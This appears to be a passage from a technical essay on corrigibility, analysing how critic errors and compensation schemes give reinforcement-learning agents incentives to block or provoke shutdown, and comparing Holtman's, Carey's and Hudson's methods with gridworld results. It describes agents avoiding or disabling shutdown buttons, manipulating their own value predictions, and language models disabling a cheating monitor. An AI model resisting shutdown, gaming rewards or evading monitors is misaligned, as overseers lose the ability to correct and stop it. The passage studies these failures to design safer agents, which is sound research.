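Suppose the critic overestimates the gap by 4. An action that raises the chance of shutdown by 0.5 then gains the agent 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the agent learns to take it if it gives up less than 2 by doing so. If the critic instead underestimates the gap by 4, an action that lowers the chance of shutdown by 0.5 also gains the agent 2, so the agent learns to block the button if it gives up less than 2 by doing so.

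The designer can use the same calculation to find how accurate the payment must be. If an action reduces the agent's reward by c and changes the chance of shutdown by Δp, the agent has no reason to take it as long as the error in the payment is smaller than c/Δp. Stacking crates in front of the button reduces the reward by 1 and lowers the chance of a press by 0.4, so the payment can be up to 2.5 too low. A critic that is within 5% of a continuing value of 100 can be off by 5, which is too much to guarantee that the agent won't stack the crates.

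*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an incentive of this kind in a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button that stops petrol car production, after which it can earn a different reward for each electric car. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press, which moves the press by 0.6 steps. When an electric car earned 1.5, the agent lobbied for a later press. When it earned 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it did not lobby. The arithmetic is the same as for the robot. At 1.5, the press reduces the agent's reward by 10 × 0.5 = 5 per step, so a delay of 0.6 steps is worth 3 before discounting, and the agent gives up only one car, worth 2, to get it.

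Holtman then had the agent itself calculate the difference between the two values when the button was pressed, and it stopped lobbying at all five levels of lobbying power compared. But this agent predicts the future perfectly, so its estimates equal the true values, and the simulation cannot show whether the difference must be correct in fact or only by the agent's estimates.

Errors matter more for pauses than for final shutdowns because a robot can be paused repeatedly. Suppose each payment is 0.1 too high, and the robot can raise the chance of a press by 0.5 at every later step with a single action, such as parking where it annoys the supervisor. It gains 0.05 per step, or about 5 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. If the action itself lowers its reward by 1, the error has to stay below about 0.02 to remove the incentive, compared with 2 for an action that affects a single press.

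The payment also has to be right in each situation, not just on average. If it is 4 too high in half the aisles and 4 too low in the rest, the robot gains by getting stopped where the payment is too high and avoiding being stopped where it is too low. Errors the robot cannot foresee, such as the noise in a fresh set of rollouts, average out and create no incentive. So when the actor is trained on real rewards, noise in the payment does much less harm than bias.

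### Mismatched and outdated critics

Trouble arises whenever the payment comes from one source and the agent's decisions depend on another. Suppose that in the two-step pause the current critic predicts 105 and 93, while an older copy of it predicts 101 and 95. The table shows how much better the agent does if someone presses the button, so a negative number is a reason to prevent the press:

| Source of the payment | Payment | Agent that decides by its current critic | Agent that learns from full returns |
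|---|---|---|---|
| Current critic | 12 | 0 | +10.01 |
| Older copy of the critic | 6 | −6 | +4.01 |
| Average of many rollouts | 1.99 | −10.01 | 0 |

The older copy suits neither agent, but a designer might calculate the payment from it, since many algorithms keep a delayed copy of the critic to make training more stable. While the critic is learning that continuing is valuable, its predictions rise and the copy's predictions lag behind. If the copy's predictions are 4 too low, the payment for a final shutdown is also 4 too low, which gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown throughout this period. For a two-step pause, most of the lag cancels and the payment is only 0.0199 × 4, or about 0.08, too low.

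Most actors learn from a mixture of real rewards and predictions, so they fall between the last two columns. With lambda-returns, the size of the incentive follows from the earlier formulas. Suppose the payment comes from the current critic, and ε is the error in its estimated gap. The lambda-return gives a weight of 1 − λ to the critic's prediction at the state where the press happens, and here the payment cancels the difference exactly. It gives the remaining weight, λ, to the lambda-return that starts from that state. If the critic's errors last along both branches, this second return still contains a share γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) of them, and the payment cancels that share too. The incentive that remains is

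λ × [1 − γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ)] × ε = λ(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) × ε

If the error ends straight after the press, the second return contains none of it and the incentive is λε. For an overestimate of 4 and γ = 0.99:

| λ in the policy update | Incentive if the error lasts | Incentive if the error ends after the press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 3.96 |
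| 1 | 4 | 4 |

Only the agent's own estimates matter when λ = 0, and only the true gap matters when λ = 1. At the standard setting of 0.95, the answer depends on the type of error. A critic that misjudges only the first moment after a press, perhaps because presses are rare, does about as much harm as it would with full returns.

Cutting the trace at a shutdown helps train the critic but can make this worse for the actor. The return after a press then ends with the prediction V̂_C, while the return without a press includes real rewards. The whole error in V̂_C replaces ε, including any part that would have cancelled from the gap in a pause.

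### Incentives that remain when the estimates match

Using the agent's own estimates has a further weakness, because the agent's reward then depends on its own predictions. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that *utility indifference* strongly encourages an agent to manipulate its own beliefs. If the warehouse robot could make its critic predict 1,000 just before a final shutdown, it would receive 1,000 for giving up work worth 100.

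The robot does not need to tamper with the critic if it can find a state that the critic overrates and get shut down there, as in the earlier door example. Holtman warns that an agent with an imperfect model will look for such errors unless its designer discounts uncertain predictions.

Indifference is also fragile. In another of Holtman's simulations, the agent could press or disable the button itself. It left the button alone if interfering lowered car production by 1% for one step, but pressed or disabled it if interfering raised production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends building the button so that interfering with it always uses up resources.

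*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a small benefit from avoiding shutdown can do. The agent in its example has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, and if it shuts down, it receives the value it would have expected from continuing. When avoiding the shutdown button slightly lowers the agent's reward, people can stop a faulty agent in time, and the expected result for them is 0.9. When avoiding the button slightly raises its reward, a faulty agent avoids it, which leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases and makes the expected result negative.

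Exact indifference also doesn't determine what the agent will do. Carey considers letting a human decide whenever the agent is indifferent, but compensation makes the agent indifferent in every state where it can shut down, so it would have to defer to the human in all of them. This defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead suggest a slight imbalance, in which the payment subtracts only 1 − κ times the shutdown value, for some small κ. Shutdown is then worth V_C + κV_S. With κ = 0.01, the robot would gain about 0.98 from a two-step pause, so an error of 1 in the estimated gap could cancel the imbalance for an actor trained on real rewards.

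### A reward that needs no subtraction

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a method that uses a single prediction instead of the difference between two. The agent can reject any shutdown request at no cost, and each of its actions includes a decision to accept or reject requests. An extra output of its neural network, called a critic head, predicts the return Q̂(s, a, reject) that the agent would get under its original rewards if it took action a and rejected any request. Hudson's 2026 revision of *Corrigibility Transformation* defines the agent's new reward as

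take a and reject requests: Q̂(s, a, reject)

take a and accept requests: Q̂(s, a, reject) + δ

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it selects the action, and the discount factor for the new reward is 0, so later rewards do not affect its choice. It receives the bonus whether or not a request arrives, and therefore gains nothing by provoking one.

Hudson's agent ignores the rewards that follow a shutdown, so there is no shutdown value to subtract. For the warehouse robot with a final shutdown and δ = 1, the values are:

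| Action | Expected original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, reject requests | 100 | 100 |
| Stack crates, reject requests | 99 | 99 |
| Leave the button alone, accept requests | 50 | 101 |
| Stack crates, accept requests | 89 | 100 |

Free rejection makes the crates pointless under the original rewards, and the bonus then makes accepting better than rejecting.

Any error in Q̂(s, a, reject) appears in both rewards for the same action a, so accepting always beats rejecting by exactly δ. Errors that differ between actions do not cancel. If the critic underestimates the value of leaving the button alone by 2, the robot rates leaving it alone and accepting at 99, and stacking crates at 100. It then stacks the crates and accepts whatever requests still get through. The critic no longer has to compare continuing with shutting down, but it still has to compare actions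 that affect the button with actions that do not. As with the gap, an error common to both kinds of action does no harm.

The predictions also have to describe what happens when the agent rejects a request. If the critic learned from accepted shutdowns as if they were rejections, it would predict 50 for leaving the button alone and 89 for stacking crates. Hudson points out that accepting and rejecting have the same consequences when no request arrives, so the critic can learn about both from steps without a request. For steps with a request, Hudson suggests that during training an agent that chooses to accept should sometimes reject anyway, with a probability that falls over time.

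Rejection must also work reliably. If one rejection in ten failed, leaving the button alone would be worth 95 and stacking crates 98, so the robot would stack crates. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* proposes having the critic predict the return given that the rejection succeeds.

Hudson's training algorithm adjusts the actor using only the critic's predictions, not sampled returns. It compares each sampled action's predicted value with an average over the sampled actions. This protects the choice between accepting and rejecting from the critic's errors, and compensating the agent before it acts removes the reward for manipulating the prediction. However, real rewards correct the actor only through the critic, much as with λ = 0, which Schulman and colleagues found too biased for their walking robots.

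The agent still has reason to take an action that prevents requests if the action also brings a small benefit, as in Carey's example. If stacking crates gained the robot 0.01, the critic would correctly predict 100.01 for stacking them, and the robot would do it. Hudson accepts that disrupting the equipment for sending requests must leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

### The gridworld experiments

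Hudson's first experiment extends the small warehouse environment from Leike and colleagues. On the way to its goal, the agent crosses two tiles that each trigger a shutdown with 90% probability. One represents the official channel, whose requests the agent can reject, and the other an unofficial channel, whose shutdowns it cannot. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the unofficial tile but leave the official one enabled and accept its requests.

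Reaching the goal earns 32, with a discount factor of 0.95, and the bonus δ is 8. Hudson compared the method with a standard actor-critic agent, agents that received an extra 2 or 128 for accepting a shutdown, and an agent that could not reject requests. Each first trained on 512 episodes that followed the best path while rejecting requests, then on 1,024 episodes of its own. Hudson repeated this with 64 random seeds:

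| Agent | Shutdown accepted, both tiles active | Shutdown accepted, only the official tile active |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson's method | 89% | 92% |
| Standard actor-critic | 6% | 8% |
| Extra reward of 2 | 6% | 8% |
| Extra reward of 128 | 9% | 9% |
| Unable to reject | 0% | 2% |

Since requests came with 90% probability, Hudson's agent accepted nearly all of them. It reached the goal in every run when the official tile was inactive. The agent that could not reject requests disabled the official tile in 62% of runs when both tiles were active and in 80% when only the official one was. This supports Hudson's argument that letting an agent freely reject requests removes its reason to interfere with the button.

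The agent with an extra reward of 128 usually rejected the shutdown request, even though accepting earned it four times as much as reaching the goal. The initial training had taught every agent to favour rejection, and 1,024 further episodes were evidently too few to reverse this. This suggests that the comparison partly measures how fast the agents learn. Hudson's method rewards acceptance at every step, while the extra reward arrives only when a shutdown happens. None of the five agents received the estimated gap as compensation, so the experiment does not show whether Hudson's method works better than compensating the agent by that amount.

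In a second experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit usually triggered a request to change their goal. When fruit was plentiful, agents given a large extra reward for accepting requests accepted 96% of them, compared with 98% under Hudson's method. When fruit was scarce, the rates were 74% with the extra reward and 95% under Hudson's method. The agent that could not reject requests picked 0.33 supervised fruit per run when fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.8 for the standard agent.

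Hudson also tested three language models, without a learned critic, on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. When the models could disable a monitor that watched for cheating, they did so 73% of the time, and a prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%. But that prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling" it, so the models may just have been following that instruction.

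### Comparison with safe interruptibility

Hudson's main objection to *Safely Interruptible Agents* is that its guarantee applies only if the state leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* argues that the agent must then have an incomplete picture of the world. An agent that can predict interruptions will take them into account. Hudson's agent, by contrast, can know exactly when a request will come and still prefer to accept it. Hudson raises a similar objection to Holtman's correction term.

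The two approaches share a practical difficulty. Hudson's agent has to reject some requests to learn what rejection is worth, just as Orseau and Armstrong's has to ignore some interruptions. A robot that trains among people will therefore sometimes carry on after someone has asked it to stop, at least while it learns. A reader of the essay objected that this learning takes many steps without a working shutdown, which seemed feasible only in a simulation. The author replied that a pretrained model would need fewer steps, and that training outside a simulation is a problem for advanced AI in general. The author also conjectures that the frequency of real rejections could fall to zero over time, but offers no proof.
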